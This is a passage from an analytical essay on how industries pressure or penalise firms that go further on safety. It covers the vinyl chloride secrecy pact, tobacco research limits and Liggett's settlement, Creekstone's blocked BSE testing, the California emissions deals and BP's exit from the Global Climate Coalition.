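Manufacturers turn vinyl chloride gas into PVC, the plastic used in pipes, flooring and cable. In the early 1970s about 6,500 Americans worked in plants that made the gas or the plastic, according to the Second Circuit's decision in *Society of the Plastics Industry, Inc. v. Occupational Safety & Health Administration* (1975). Thousands more shaped PVC into products and breathed the gas that escaped when they heated the plastic.

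For years the accepted limit for the air in these plants was 500 parts per million (ppm). In 1961 Dow Chemical reported slight liver damage in animals exposed to as little as 100 ppm, and recommended a limit of 50 ppm. The private body of hygienists that set such limits rejected the recommendation, and the industry kept the limit at 500 ppm.

The makers' trade association, the Manufacturing Chemists Association, later paid the University of Michigan to study workers whose fingertip bones were softening. Soffritti, Sass and colleagues report in *Vinyl chloride*, a history published by the European Environment Agency, that in 1969 the researchers advised keeping vinyl chloride below 50 ppm. A committee of the association voted seven to three against accepting the report as written. It unanimously accepted a version that called the cause of the disease unknown and mentioned 50 ppm only as a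 sign of adequate ventilation.

In May 1970 an Italian doctor, P. L. Viola, announced that rats breathing 30,000 ppm of vinyl chloride had developed cancer. This concentration was 60 times the workplace limit, and he warned against drawing conclusions about people from the results. Several European makers, including ICI of Britain and Montedison of Italy, then helped pay for much larger tests at lower doses, run by Cesare Maltoni, a cancer researcher in Bologna.

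### The 1972 secrecy pact

The American companies were planning their own animal tests and wanted to see Maltoni's results first. In August 1972 the Europeans offered to cooperate if the Americans disclosed nothing without their consent.

An association official set out the terms for sharing the data in a letter that October, *Preliminary Notice of Meeting of the Technical Task Group* (Johnson, 1972). Only members of a small task group could receive the data, and they "should feel honor bound" to keep it inside their own companies until they had formal permission to release it. They could not even discuss it with the association's occupational health committee.

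The offer was hard to refuse, because a company that turned it down would not find out what the Europeans had learned about its own product. In return, the company could not warn anyone outside the pact. The Europeans did not need fines to enforce this, because they could stop sharing their findings with any company that broke the agreement.

There was also a respectable argument for the pact. The Manufacturing Chemists Association's *Vinyl Chloride Chronology*, a 1974 press release, says that the Europeans wanted to avoid speculation about unvalidated results. It adds that the Americans pledged secrecy "with great reluctance", because repeating the European work would have wasted time. Researchers do often keep early data private. But the argument is weaker when people are breathing the substance every day, and the pact could have exempted results that bore on their safety.

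Accounts differ on when the Americans learned the results. Soffritti and colleagues date this to a meeting in Washington on 14 November 1972, where an ICI official refused to speak until everyone had cleared the tables of note paper. The Manufacturing Chemists Association maintains that the Europeans released no data that day because the Americans had not yet agreed to secrecy. January 1973 is the safer date, since an American delegation visited Maltoni that month and the appeals court also gives January.

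By then Maltoni had found tumours of the ear canal, liver and kidneys in rats exposed to 250 ppm, half the legal limit of 500 ppm for American workers. He had found none in rats exposed to 50 ppm.

### The meeting with federal officials

Also in January 1973, the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), which researches workplace hazards for the US government, asked the public and the industry for information on the dangers of vinyl chloride. The American companies did not pass on Maltoni's findings. In April the association asked the Europeans to help present them to the government, and the Europeans agreed in June. The two sides met NIOSH on 17 July.

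Soffritti and colleagues write that nobody at this meeting mentioned the tumours at 250 ppm. They rely on *Deceit and Denial*, a 2002 book by the historians Gerald Markowitz and David Rosner, which seems to be wrong on this point. Best (1973) sent the association's confidential notes to member companies three days after the meeting, in *Vinyl Chloride Research Program*. The notes record David Duffield, an ICI doctor, giving 250 ppm as the lowest level at which tumours had appeared. The appeals court also found that NIOSH learned of the result on the day of the meeting.

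The companies made the result easy to overlook. Duffield first questioned parts of Viola's study, then reported that an exhaustive examination of ICI's employees had found no sign of a hazard. He said the rat tests had produced "some tumors" but that nobody had drawn firm conclusions yet. He gave the figure of 250 only when a NIOSH official asked. The notes do not record him describing the tumours as liver or kidney cancers, or anyone pointing out that 250 was half the legal limit. NIOSH's director called the meeting highly useful.

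The association defended itself two years later in *Science*. Clark (1975), in *Vinyl Chloride*, acknowledged the agreement not to reveal the Italian data but compared it to ordinary research contracts. He also pointed out that a scientist from the US National Cancer Institute had attended an April 1973 conference in Bologna where Maltoni showed a table of his early results. The Harvard biologist John Edsall, who had accused the association of deceiving NIOSH, replied that the ominous animal findings caused no major alarm until workers began to get cancer.

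Edsall's complaint applies to the government too. Federal officials had the 250 ppm figure for six months and left the limit at 500.

### Goodrich reports the deaths

B.F. Goodrich was the largest American maker of PVC. John Creech, a doctor at its plant in Louisville, Kentucky, learned that three former workers there had died of angiosarcoma of the liver, a cancer that struck no more than about 30 Americans a year. The deaths came in September 1971, March 1973 and December 1973. Goodrich told NIOSH on 22 January 1974 and announced its investigation the next day.

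Goodrich's decision to report the deaths did not break the pact, which covered the European research and not the health of the company's own workers. Goodrich was not especially inclined to disclose health problems. Soffritti and colleagues report that when Creech found the bone disease at the plant in 1964, the company's medical director told another plant's doctor to look for cases "as quietly as possible". Three deaths from such a rare cancer at one plant would have been much harder to keep quiet. The same historians think the decision was also influenced by Maltoni's results, which linked the gas to tumours of the same kind.

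There is no sign that rivals punished Goodrich. Several reported deaths among their own workers: Union Carbide in February, Goodyear in March and Firestone in April. After Goodrich's disclosure, a company that stayed silent risked looking as if it was hiding something.

The legal limit then fell quickly:

| Date | Lowest dose reported to cause harm in animals | US workplace limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1961 | 100 ppm (liver damage) | 500 ppm, as a recommendation |
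| January 1973 | 100 ppm (liver damage), 250 ppm (cancer) | 500 ppm |
| April 1974 | 50 ppm (cancer) | 50 ppm, as an emergency measure |
| October 1974 | 50 ppm (cancer) | 1 ppm, averaged over eight hours |

The association had commissioned the tests on mice that produced the new evidence of cancer at 50 ppm, and it passed the result to the government within a day. Its contract required publication, unlike the deal with the Europeans.

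The makers challenged the 1 ppm limit in court as unnecessary and impossible to meet, but lost in January 1975. Justice Tom Clark, writing for the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, described "continued procrastination on the part of the industry". Soffritti and colleagues report that the industry had predicted costs of up to $90 billion, while a later analysis put them at $278 million.

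The pact probably caused only a small part of the delay. It kept the 250 ppm result from NIOSH for about six months and from most of the public for about a year, but Dow had publicly recommended a 50 ppm limit 13 years before the government required it. The men who died in Louisville had also received most of their exposure before the pact existed. A stronger criticism of the pact is that it stopped companies from warning workers who were still breathing the gas.

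Much of the evidence comes from files that a Louisiana lawyer obtained in a lawsuit for a chemical worker's widow. Companies later attacked the two historians who used the files in *Deceit and Denial*. Wiener (2005) recounts in *The Chemical Industry Attack on 2 Historians* that lawyers for Dow, Goodrich and others subpoenaed five academics who had recommended publishing the book. The companies also hired a historian to argue that the two had behaved unethically, mainly because they knew who was reviewing their manuscript. Markowitz, one of the historians, was an expert witness against the industry at the time, so the companies had an ordinary legal reason to test his work, but questioning his publisher's reviewers went well beyond that.

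### Cigarette makers' limits on research

A secret study can leak. A study that nobody carries out cannot, and cigarette makers reached an understanding that relied on this.

On 17 August 2006, Judge Gladys Kessler of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled for the government in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc* (2006), a civil racketeering case. She found that the big cigarette makers had denied and distorted the dangers of smoking for decades. Cancer Research UK's *Big tobacco firms guilty of racketeering rules US court* (2006) reported that the trial had revealed a "gentleman's agreement" among the companies not to do biological research on smoking and disease, especially tests on live animals, in their own laboratories.

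The agreement protected each company from the others' discoveries. If Reynolds had proved in its own laboratory that smoke caused disease in animals, smokers could have used the result against Philip Morris as well. The companies could still pay for outside research through their joint Council for Tobacco Research, where their lawyers supervised some projects.

In 1970 Reynolds closed its animal laboratory in Winston-Salem, North Carolina, and dismissed the scientists. The closure fits the agreement, although a company worried about lawsuits could have made the same decision alone. Research bans are difficult to police because companies cannot easily see what happens inside a rival's laboratory. Philip Morris bought a laboratory in Cologne, Germany, in 1971 and had animal tests done there.

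Scientists at Liggett, the smallest of the major cigarette makers, developed a cigarette known as XA by treating the tobacco with palladium and magnesium nitrate. When they painted the residue from its smoke on the skin of mice, it caused far fewer tumours than the residue from ordinary cigarettes, but Liggett never put XA on the market.

James Mold, who had helped to run the research, testified that Liggett's president told him someone at Philip Morris had threatened to retaliate if Liggett sold such a cigarette. This second-hand account is weak evidence that Philip Morris made the threat. Liggett also had its own reasons to stop, because it could hardly advertise XA as less likely to cause cancer without implying that its other brands did cause it, and smokers' lawyers would have quoted the advertisements in court. The saw makers had a similar worry about customers who owned older saws.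 A threat may have added to Liggett's fear, but XA might have failed without one. The result on mouse skin also does not prove that XA would have been safer for smokers.

### How a joint-defence agreement works

In the US, attorney-client privilege generally keeps a client's confidential conversations with its lawyer out of court. A client usually loses this protection if it shares those conversations with an outsider. Courts make an exception for parties with a common legal interest, so companies facing similar lawsuits can share their lawyers' memos, witness interviews and expert advice with each other without having to show them to the plaintiffs.

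A joint-defence agreement sets the terms on which its members share confidential legal information. Each member promises to keep what it learns from the others confidential. A member can usually release its private conversations with its own lawyers, but it cannot release shared material without the consent of every member concerned. This duty continues after a member leaves the agreement.

Joint defence agreements save money for honest defendants too. If five manufacturers share expert work that costs 10 units, each pays 2. A manufacturer that settles some of its cases and leaves the group may still need 6 units' worth of that work for its remaining cases, and must pay for all of it alone. Leaving is cheap only for a company that can settle nearly all its cases at once.

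A joint defence agreement also limits what a departing company can offer plaintiffs. They usually care more about evidence against the big firms than about a small firm's money, and much of that evidence may be in shared files. If the small firm tries to hand those files over, its former partners can ask a judge to stop it. Its lawyers may also have to withdraw if they know the other members' secrets, which may explain why Smith & Wesson's law firm dropped it.

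These protections cover communications with lawyers but not the underlying facts, so a chemist can still testify about what an experiment found. They also do not cover communications that a client used to further a crime or fraud. If someone alleges this, a judge can read the documents privately and decide whether to release them.

### Liggett settles

Liggett had about 2% of the American cigarette market and very little money. In March 1996 it became the first tobacco company to settle a health-related lawsuit.

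Liggett negotiated its settlement with smokers in secret. The Los Angeles Times' *Tobacco Firm Agrees to Settle a Health Suit* reports that the two sides met in New York, Miami and Memphis over about three months. Bennett LeBow, who controlled Liggett's parent company, believed a leak would be catastrophic. A lawyer for the smokers said other tobacco companies would have done whatever they could to disrupt the talks.

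Liggett settled the main class action cheaply, agreeing to pay up to 5% of its pre-tax income for 25 years, or about $550,000 a year based on its latest profit of $11 million. It could cancel the deal if the other companies won the case. John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia University, compared the deal to a plea bargain, in which prosecutors give the best terms to the first defendant who cooperates.

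LeBow also settled because he was trying to take control of RJR Nabisco, the owner of Reynolds, and the settlement removed one obstacle to his plan to split up the company. Reynolds called it "an irresponsible and reckless ploy". Coffee saw a further advantage for LeBow, who could release documents about an industry conspiracy and hurt his competitors more than himself. This looks a lot like raising rivals' costs, but it also gave the public information it should have had long before.

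Investors seem to have thought the settlement helped Liggett and hurt the others. Shares in Liggett's parent rose $1.50, or about 18%, to $9.875, while Philip Morris shares fell a little over 3%.

An appeals court threw out the national class action two months later, which made that part of Liggett's deal moot. But smokers' lawyers then filed about 20 new class actions in individual states, and more states sued to recover the cost of treating smokers, so Liggett could still have gone bankrupt.

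On 20 March 1997 it signed a much broader settlement. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Tobacco Company Admits Smoking Leads to Cancer*, Liggett agreed to:

- pay 25% of its pre-tax profits into a settlement fund for 25 years;
- acknowledge that smoking causes cancer and heart disease, that nicotine is addictive, and that the industry marketed cigarettes to minors;
- label its cigarettes as addictive;
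- hand over internal documents and provide employees as witnesses against the other companies.

A quarter of the company's latest annual profit of about $8 million would have been $2 million a year, or $50 million over 25 years if profits had stayed the same. The state officials who signed said openly that they cared more about the evidence than the money.

That same day, Philip Morris, Reynolds, Brown & Williamson and Lorillard obtained a restraining order from a state judge in Winston-Salem, where Reynolds was based, forbidding Liggett to release documents that the four companies considered privileged. Industry officials also circulated LeBow's sworn testimony from 1993, in which he denied believing that tobacco was addictive.

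Liggett also stood to lose financial help. The lawsuits had put Liggett under such strain that Philip Morris had been paying part of its legal fees. A subsidy like this can keep a weak company in line without any threat, since both sides know the payments will probably stop if the company settles.

### Why the restraining order failed

The settlement already set out a procedure for disputed documents. Liggett was to file them with each court hearing a tobacco case, rather than give them directly to the states' lawyers, and each judge would decide what to release. Officials said the papers were already on their way to court clerks around the country when the four companies got their order. A North Carolina judge could restrain Liggett but could not decide whether a document was privileged in a Florida or Mississippi court.

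Over the following months, judges read some of the files. The Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Threatened by New Disclosures* describes a 160-page list of the Liggett documents. The list included notes that Liggett's lawyers took at meetings of the Committee of Counsel, where the companies' lawyers planned their common legal strategy.

In Florida, judges ruled that eight industry documents should become public because they contained evidence that the companies had used lawyers to commit fraud and hide research. A Mississippi judge saw signs of fraud in ten of the Liggett papers. In Minnesota, a judge found enough evidence of crime or fraud to order the release of industry documents to the state.

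Liggett was responsible for only some of the disclosures in 1997. The newspaper attributes four of five recent decisions to Liggett's documents, but the rulings it describes in New York and Kansas concerned other research files, and the Kansas order came in February, before Liggett's settlement. The companies appealed every ruling, and Florida's lawyers had to file 75 motions to get documents the industry withheld. The restraining order did not keep the papers from judges, but the industry's wider resistance delayed their publication.

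The order also came too late to deter Liggett, which had already signed the settlement. Going back would have meant facing the lawsuits again after admitting that its products caused cancer. The other companies could have put more pressure on Liggett during the talks if they had known about them. Liggett also had less to lose than a healthy company. LeBow said that the settlement removed the threat of "potentially bankrupting judgments", and the loss of a legal subsidy was minor by comparison.

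By the summer of 1997 the other companies were also seeking a national settlement, worth $368.5 billion. A 2% share of that would have been over $7 billion, roughly 150 times what Liggett had promised to pay, based on its profits at the time. The comparison is crude, because Liggett could never have paid that much and the two deals covered different claims, but it gives some idea of how much a small company could gain by settling first. It is harder to say how far Liggett pushed the others to negotiate, since the number of state lawsuits was growing anyway.

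Liggett's decision seems to have helped it later too. In 2006, Judge Kessler ruled against the other big cigarette makers but did not find Liggett liable, according to California Healthline's *Federal Judge Rules Against Tobacco Companies*.

### How the 1998 settlement penalised outsiders

Congress did not pass the legislation that the $368.5 billion deal needed. In November 1998 the four largest companies instead signed the Master Settlement Agreement with 46 states. They accepted limits on advertising, such as a ban on cartoon characters, and promised the states payments that officials estimated at $206 billion over the first 25 years.

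The companies that had settled would have to raise prices to cover the payments, and a manufacturer that had not signed could undercut them. They therefore wanted to make it expensive for other manufacturers not to settle, whereas before 1998 Liggett had risked punishment for settling.

They did this by giving the states a financial reason to act. If the participating companies together lose more than 2 percentage points of market share compared with 1997, and an independent consultant finds that the settlement was a significant cause, their payments can fall by 3% for each further point. Suppose they lose 6 points. The first 2 do not count, and the other 4 reduce the payments by 12%. (A different formula applies to very large losses.)

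A state can avoid its part of this reduction by passing and diligently enforcing an escrow law, which requires a cigarette maker either to join the settlement or to deposit money for every cigarette it sells in the state. From 2007 the basic rate was about 1.9 cents a cigarette, or 38 cents a pack, before an adjustment for inflation. The deposit pays the state if it later wins a case against the company. The company can collect the interest, and after 25 years it gets back whatever remains. The deposit therefore costs less than a tax of the same size, but a small company may struggle to tie up so much cash.

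A loophole in the first escrow laws let cigarette makers avoid most of the cost by concentrating their sales in a few states. The laws refunded any deposit above the state's share of what the company would have paid nationally as a member of the settlement. If a maker sold all its cigarettes in a state that received 2% of the national payments, it could get back roughly 98% of its deposit. Legislatures later changed the formula.

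The arrangement avoids the problem in the earlier worked example, where each rival waited for another to pay for the punishment. States enforce the rules here, and a state that neglects enforcement can lose money to states that don't. In 2013 arbitrators found that six states had not diligently enforced their laws in 2003, which exposed them to large cuts in their payments.

The settlement also rewarded small companies that joined early. A maker that signed within 90 days owed nothing on sales up to its 1998 market share or 125% of its 1997 share, whichever was higher. Liggett joined and received a permanent exemption on about 1.65% of the national market. Its larger rivals, which had taken it to court in 1997, had to pay on all their sales, so Liggett now had a cost advantage over them.

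Whether the agreement works as a minimum standard depends on how one views the companies that did not join it. It discourages companies from avoiding the advertising limits and the cost of smoking-related disease. But some of those outside it were new companies that had taken no part in the old deception, and the escrow laws make it harder for them to compete with companies that had. Higher prices reduce smoking, but they also help the big companies pay for the settlement without losing as many customers to cheaper brands.

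### The 2026 social-media settlements

A young woman identified as K.G.M. sued Snap, TikTok, Meta and YouTube in Los Angeles, alleging that they had designed their platforms to addict young users. Snap settled on 20 January 2026. TikTok reached an agreement in principle on 27 January, hours before jury selection, according to Bloomberg Government's *TikTok Joins Snap Settling Youth Addiction Suit Before Trial* (2026). The claims against Meta and YouTube went ahead.

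No sign has emerged so far that Meta or YouTube criticised, sued or otherwise penalised the two companies for settling. This is only weak evidence that nothing happened, because complaints between co-defendants' lawyers would normally stay private.

Meta and YouTube also had much less reason to retaliate against Snap and TikTok than the tobacco companies had to retaliate against Liggett. Liggett made public admissions and promised documents and witnesses against its rivals. Snap and TikTok kept their terms confidential, and neither is known to have admitted a hazard or agreed to help the plaintiff against the others. The Daily Journal's *Snap settles social media addiction litigation ahead of trial* quotes a joint statement from Snap and the plaintiff's lawyer, which said the parties were pleased to have resolved the matter amicably. A confidential settlement with one person can still encourage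 other people to sue, but it gives them little new evidence.

Settling soon became more common than continuing to fight the lawsuits. In May 2026 YouTube joined Snap and TikTok in settling a later case, leaving Meta as the only defendant that had not settled, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Snap, YouTube and TikTok settle social media addiction lawsuit* (2026).

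## Using trade associations and government against a firm that goes further

Companies that want to stop a firm that leads on safety can ask the government to act against it if the firm needs a permit or relies on a rule that officials can repeal. They often do this through a trade association, which can lobby a department or join a lawsuit. They can also spend on elections, as some AI investors do through political groups called super PACs. US law broadly protects lobbying from antitrust suits, even when the lobbying is meant to hurt a competitor.

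Government action can also solve the timing problem in the earlier worked example, because a regulator can keep the safeguard off the market from the start by refusing permission.

### Creekstone's plan to test every animal

In December 2003 the US found its first case of mad cow disease, in Washington State. People who eat infected beef can develop a fatal brain disease, and most foreign buyers quickly banned American beef. Japan and South Korea had bought 57% of US beef exports by value that year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Mad Cow Disease* (2005). Harling and Lyford's *Overcoming National Regulations Limiting International Trade* puts total exports at $3.8 billion, so the two countries' share was about $2.2 billion.

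Japan tested every animal it slaughtered for BSE and wanted exporters to do the same. Creekstone Farms, a Kansas packer that made about a fifth of its sales in Japan, built a laboratory at its plant and planned to test all of the roughly 300,000 Black Angus cattle it slaughtered each year. Leatherbiz's *Kansas beef exporter runs into BSE test opposition* (2004) put the cost at $20 a test, which Creekstone expected to recover by selling tongue, liver and other specialty cuts to Japan at premium prices.

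That comes to $6 million a year. Creekstone claimed to be losing $200,000 a day in revenue, according to the D.C. Circuit's *Creekstone Farms Premium Beef, L.L.C. v. Department of Agriculture* (2008), so a month of lost sales was worth as much as a year of tests. (Lost revenue is not the same as lost profit, but the plan was clearly affordable.)

Creekstone could not buy the test kits without permission from the US Department of Agriculture (USDA). It asked in February 2004, and the department refused on 8 April. Bill Hawks, the under secretary responsible, said the testing "would have implied a consumer safety aspect that is not scientifically warranted", as CIDRAP News' *USDA won't let firm test its cattle for BSE* (2004) reported.

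### Why the large packers objected

The large packers thought that if one company tested all its cattle, the rest would have to follow. In The Holmes Report's *USDA blocks responsible food safety measures*, Jan Lyons, president of the National Cattlemen's Beef Association, predicts that Creekstone's testing "would become the international standard and the domestic standard, too".

Steve Hunt, who ran the fourth-largest packer, estimated that universal testing would cost nearly $1 billion a year. Packers slaughtered about 34 million cattle in 2003, so his figure is just under $30 a head, within the $20 to $55 range that Harling and Lyford report. Tyson, the industry leader, slaughtered 30,000 cattle a day and would have paid at least $600,000 a day. Packers would also have had to keep carcasses apart while waiting for results, and their profit margins were only about 2% of sales.

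Creekstone's $6 million decision could therefore have cost the industry more than 150 times as much. That is a strong motive to stop a firm that goes further, but also a reasonable objection if the tests achieve very little.

The industry was divided. The American Meat Institute, to which Creekstone belonged, opposed universal testing, but its president was reluctant to criticise the company. R-CALF USA, a ranchers' group that competed with the cattlemen's association, asked the department to let Creekstone go ahead.

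It is unclear how much the packers influenced the refusal. *Entrepreneurship Gets Slaughtered*, an opinion article in the Los Angeles Times, alleged that the department acted "apparently at the behest of Creekstone's competitors". The cattlemen's association had publicly opposed the plan two weeks before the decision, and its former chief economist was a deputy under secretary at the department. These facts show that the large packers had a sympathetic hearing, but the department had its own reasons to refuse and might have done so anyway.

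### Whether the tests would have misled buyers

The department's best argument was that a negative result on a young animal means very little. The test looks for abnormal proteins in the brain after slaughter, and usually detects them only in the last two or three months before symptoms appear. Symptoms take two to eight years to develop, five on average. A calf infected at birth would typically first test positive at nearly five years old, or at about 21 months in the fastest cases. Most American cattle go to slaughter between 18 and 22 months.

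Infected cattle were also very rare. From June 2004 the department tested more than 750,000 animals, focusing on those at highest risk, and found two cases. Even at that rate, Creekstone would have slaughtered less than one infected animal a year, and its test would probably have missed any that it did. Shoppers who saw "tested for mad cow disease" on a packet might well have wrongly thought the beef was safer.

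Hawks overstated the case when he said the disease "does not appear in younger animals" (UPI, 2004). In court, the department claimed only that cattle under 30 months rarely show symptoms.

A ban was also a heavy-handed way to prevent a misleading label. The department could have let Creekstone test its cattle and required it to disclose that the test cannot detect early infections. Many of Creekstone's retail customers wanted the tests but said they probably would not advertise them. The Japanese government knew what it was asking for, since it had introduced universal testing to reassure its own public after mishandling an outbreak.

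Lyons also told eFeedLink (2004) that private testing could disrupt the government's trade talks with Japan. If one American company accepted Japan's demand for testing, Japan would have less reason to drop it for the others. Her argument gained some support when Japan agreed in principle in October 2004 to admit some untested American beef, and resumed imports in July 2006. But the strategy made Creekstone wait more than two years for the sake of companies that did not want to test.

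Creekstone sued in 2006. The department relied on a 1913 law that Congress had passed after farmers bought useless serum for hog cholera. The law covers products for the "treatment" of animals, and Creekstone argued that testing a dead cow was not treatment. A district judge agreed, but in August 2008 the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 that treatment could include diagnosis and that the department could restrict who used the kits.

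Chief Judge David Sentelle dissented. He thought Creekstone wanted only to assure foreign buyers that its beef was as well tested as their own. The majority sent the case back to the lower court without deciding whether the refusal was reasonable, and Creekstone could still argue there that the department had acted arbitrarily.

### The 2019 California emissions deal

Creekstone needed the government's permission. In 2019 four carmakers made a deal with a state to go further than federal rules would soon require.

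In July, while the Trump administration was preparing to freeze limits on greenhouse gases from new cars, Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen agreed with California to keep reducing emissions through 2026 on all the cars they sold in the United States. According to the California Air Resources Board's *California and major automakers reach groundbreaking framework agreement on clean emission standards*, emissions would fall by 3.7% a year for five years. The existing rules required 4.7% a year for four years. Either schedule would cut emissions by about 17% in total.

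The four companies were leaders only compared with the planned freeze, because they got an extra year to reach a target that already applied to them. In return, they agreed not to challenge California's power to set its own limits, which a dozen other states followed.

In October their rivals General Motors, Toyota, Fiat Chrysler and ten smaller carmakers announced that they would side with the administration in a lawsuit over whether California could keep that power. Their spokesman, John Bozzella, complained of "multiple, overlapping and inconsistent standards", but said the group still wanted a compromise with annual improvements (Krisher and Knickmeyer, 2019, *Automakers side with Trump in legal fight with California*).

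This was a weak sanction, if it was one at all. The rivals were fighting over a rule that would bind them, and GM, Toyota and Fiat Chrysler made more of their money from large vehicles with high fuel consumption than most competitors did. A win for the administration would have left the four companies with a stricter commitment than everyone else, but none of the rivals threatened or stopped doing business with them. The rivals may have been under pressure too. *STATEMENT* (2019), from the environmental research group WRI, cites a *New York Times* report that the rivals joined the case after a representative of the administration pressed them to.

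### The antitrust inquiry

The administration treated the four companies much more harshly than their rivals did. On 21 August 2019, President Trump attacked Ford on Twitter for not wanting to fight California's regulators. The next day, the Justice Department opened an inquiry into whether the four had broken antitrust law by agreeing with one another to limit emissions.

John Elias, a career lawyer in the antitrust division, reported the inquiry to the department's inspector general. He told Congress that political appointees had ordered staff to open it that same day (Elias, 2020, *Testimony of John W. Elias*). The enforcement lawyers who took over the case doubted its legal and factual basis and asked for more time, but the head of the division wrote to the carmakers anyway.

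Five days before he testified, the U.S. Department of Justice (2020) had given a different account in a letter to a senator. It said staff had been evaluating the deal since early August, and that the published terms looked like an agreement among competitors. All four companies had signed a single document containing the words "we all agree".

Both accounts could be true. Elias himself said that staff had turned an earlier analysis into the memorandum that opened the case. The wording of the document raised a fair question, and the tweets probably explain why officials asked it in such a hurry.

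The inquiry is harder to defend in its later months. In October the carmakers explained that each had made its own agreement with California, and by 8 November the department had sworn statements to that effect. According to Elias, political appointees then told staff to investigate California's plan to buy state vehicles only from companies that met its limits. The state bought fewer than 2,700 vehicles a year. The department closed the inquiry in February 2020 and has denied acting improperly.

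California's governor, Gavin Newsom, called the inquiry an attempt to stop more carmakers from joining, according to BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. closes antitrust probe of automakers over emissions deal*. Volvo still joined the original four when they signed their final agreements, as the California Air Resources Board's *Framework Agreements on Clean Cars* records. This time each company signed separately. There is no sign that a rival carmaker asked for the inquiry, so it is better evidence of government retaliation than of peer pressure.

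Truck makers fared worse with a similar deal. In 2023 four companies with about 99% of the US heavy-truck market signed a joint agreement with California and promised to meet its limits even if courts ruled that the state had no power to impose them. The FTC's *Statement of the Federal Trade Commission Regarding The Clean Truck Partnership Investigation* (2025) explains that the agency closed its antitrust inquiry after the companies agreed in writing to treat the deal as unenforceable. Their trade association promised not to negotiate another like it. The agency did not decide whether anyone had broken the law.

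### How the rivals changed sides, twice

GM left the litigation in November 2020, weeks after Joe Biden won the presidential election, and invited other carmakers to do the same. The Hill's *GM reverses on Trump, exits suit challenging California's tougher emissions standards* quotes GM's letter, which described the aims of GM, California and the president-elect as "aligned". Nissan followed in December. Toyota, Fiat Chrysler, Hyundai and several others left on 2 February 2021, calling the move "a gesture of good faith" (Shepardson, 2021, *Toyota, Fiat Chrysler drop support for Trump effort to bar California emissions*).

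Their support for California lasted about as long as the Biden administration. According to Fast Company (2025), GM lobbied the Senate in May 2025 to block California's plan to end sales of new petrol cars by 2035, and emailed its employees asking for help. The Senate voted to block the plan. Bozzella, who by then led the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the main carmakers' association, said in its *Automaker Statement on Senate Repeal of California Gas Vehicle Ban* (2025) that the sales targets "were never achievable".

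He also changed his tone on federal limits. In March 2024 he attended the launch of Biden's stricter emission rules and called their goals a "stretch". When the Trump administration repealed the rules in February 2026, he called them "unachievable", according to Roll Call's *EPA's end to endangerment finding eases rules for carmakers* (2026). That June, carmakers asked a court not to bring the rules back, warning that they might have to restrict sales of petrol cars (Guillén, *Automakers urge court not to reinstate Biden climate standards*, 2026).

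The timing of both reversals suggests that the industry's shared position depended heavily on who was in the White House. Politics does not explain everything, since the 2035 rule required much more of carmakers than the 2019 deal had, and demand for electric cars had been weaker than they hoped. California's powers remain in dispute. *Court Stalls EPA Plan to Override California's Vehicle Pollution Standards* (Beamer, 2026) reported that in September 2026 a judge temporarily stopped the federal government from making the state's decades-old exemption subject to congressional approval.

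### BP leaves the Global Climate Coalition

A firm that disagrees with its trade association can also leave. The best-known example is BP, which left the Global Climate Coalition in the 1990s. The coalition was a US lobby that opposed compulsory cuts in greenhouse gases. Its members included oil companies, carmakers and other trade associations, such as the American Petroleum Institute.

BP left in late 1996 or 1997 (accounts differ). On 19 May 1997 its chief executive, John Browne, argued in a speech at Stanford University that companies should consider climate policy before the science was conclusive, "when the possibility cannot be discounted". No other head of a major oil company had gone so far in public.

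Browne later recalled that people at the American Petroleum Institute said he had "left the church". The reaction seems to have stopped at criticism. BP remained a member of the institute, and within three years it had bought two large American oil companies, Amoco and Arco.

Other companies left the coalition more slowly. Shell left in 1998 and Ford in December 1999, followed by DaimlerChrysler, Texaco and General Motors in early 2000. BP made it easier for them to leave, but Ford didn't do so until two and a half years after BP's speech, when it had a new chairman who wanted a greener reputation. The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on cutting emissions, had also made membership more embarrassing.

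After GM left, the Global Climate Coalition reorganised itself to admit only trade associations, so a company could support its work through an association without being listed as a member. The coalition shut down in early 2002, claiming that it had served its purpose. It had some grounds for the claim, since President George W. Bush had rejected the Kyoto Protocol in March 2001, and a State Department briefing note prepared for a meeting with the coalition that June credited its members with influencing his decision.

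The exits damaged the coalition more than its position, because much of the opposition moved to other bodies or was already there. In 1998, a year after Browne's speech, a leaked plan showed that a group convened by the American Petroleum Institute had discussed a campaign to stress doubts about climate science. The institute said the plan was only a proposal.

The exits meant that politicians could no longer assume all large oil companies and carmakers opposed action on climate change. BP also showed that an oil company could cheaply cut emissions from its own operations. It promised to bring them 10% below their 1990 level by 2010 and announced in 2002 that it had already done so. The target did not cover the much larger emissions from the fuel BP sold.

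BP did not stay a leader. In 2018 it spent about $13 million to help defeat a proposed carbon fee in Washington State, arguing that the measure exempted too many polluters. In 2020 it promised to cut its oil and gas output by 40% by 2030, and left three American trade associations over climate policy. It reduced the target to about 25% in 2023 and dropped it in February 2025, when it announced higher spending on oil and gas. Leaving the associations had separated BP from its peers' lobbying position, but investors still compared its returns with those of rivals that stuck with oil, and complained that BP's were lower.

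### When leaving an association works

Leaving a trade association works best for a large company. BP could lobby governments without help, and its departure made news around the world. Creekstone was much smaller, with annual revenue of about $200 million compared with Tyson's $13 billion, and the American Meat Institute could easily have managed without its dues.

It also helps if other firms are ready to follow. A company that leaves alone may make its association more united, because the remaining members agree more with one another. In 2020 GM invited the other carmakers on its side of the lawsuit to leave, and all of them did within about three months, but they were reacting to the same election as GM and might have left without the invitation. BP waited much longer for other firms to follow it.

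A firm that leaves a trade association can be less isolated if it has another to join. In May 1998 BP became one of 13 founding members of a business council at the Pew Center on Global Climate Change, which accepted that the science justified action. Members could again speak to politicians as a group, and companies thinking of leaving the coalition had an alternative. But another association is little use when the government controls what the firm needs. R-CALF supported Creekstone, for example, but this did not get the company any test kits.

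Even a company like BP loses influence by leaving a trade association, because a large member that stays can sometimes block or soften the association's statements. BP left the Global Climate Coalition but kept its seat at the American Petroleum Institute. The institute went on opposing most compulsory limits for two decades. It endorsed a price on carbon only in March 2021, two months after the French oil company Total announced it was leaving over climate policy.

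## Peer pressure on nuclear, chemical and DNA-synthesis firms that fall short

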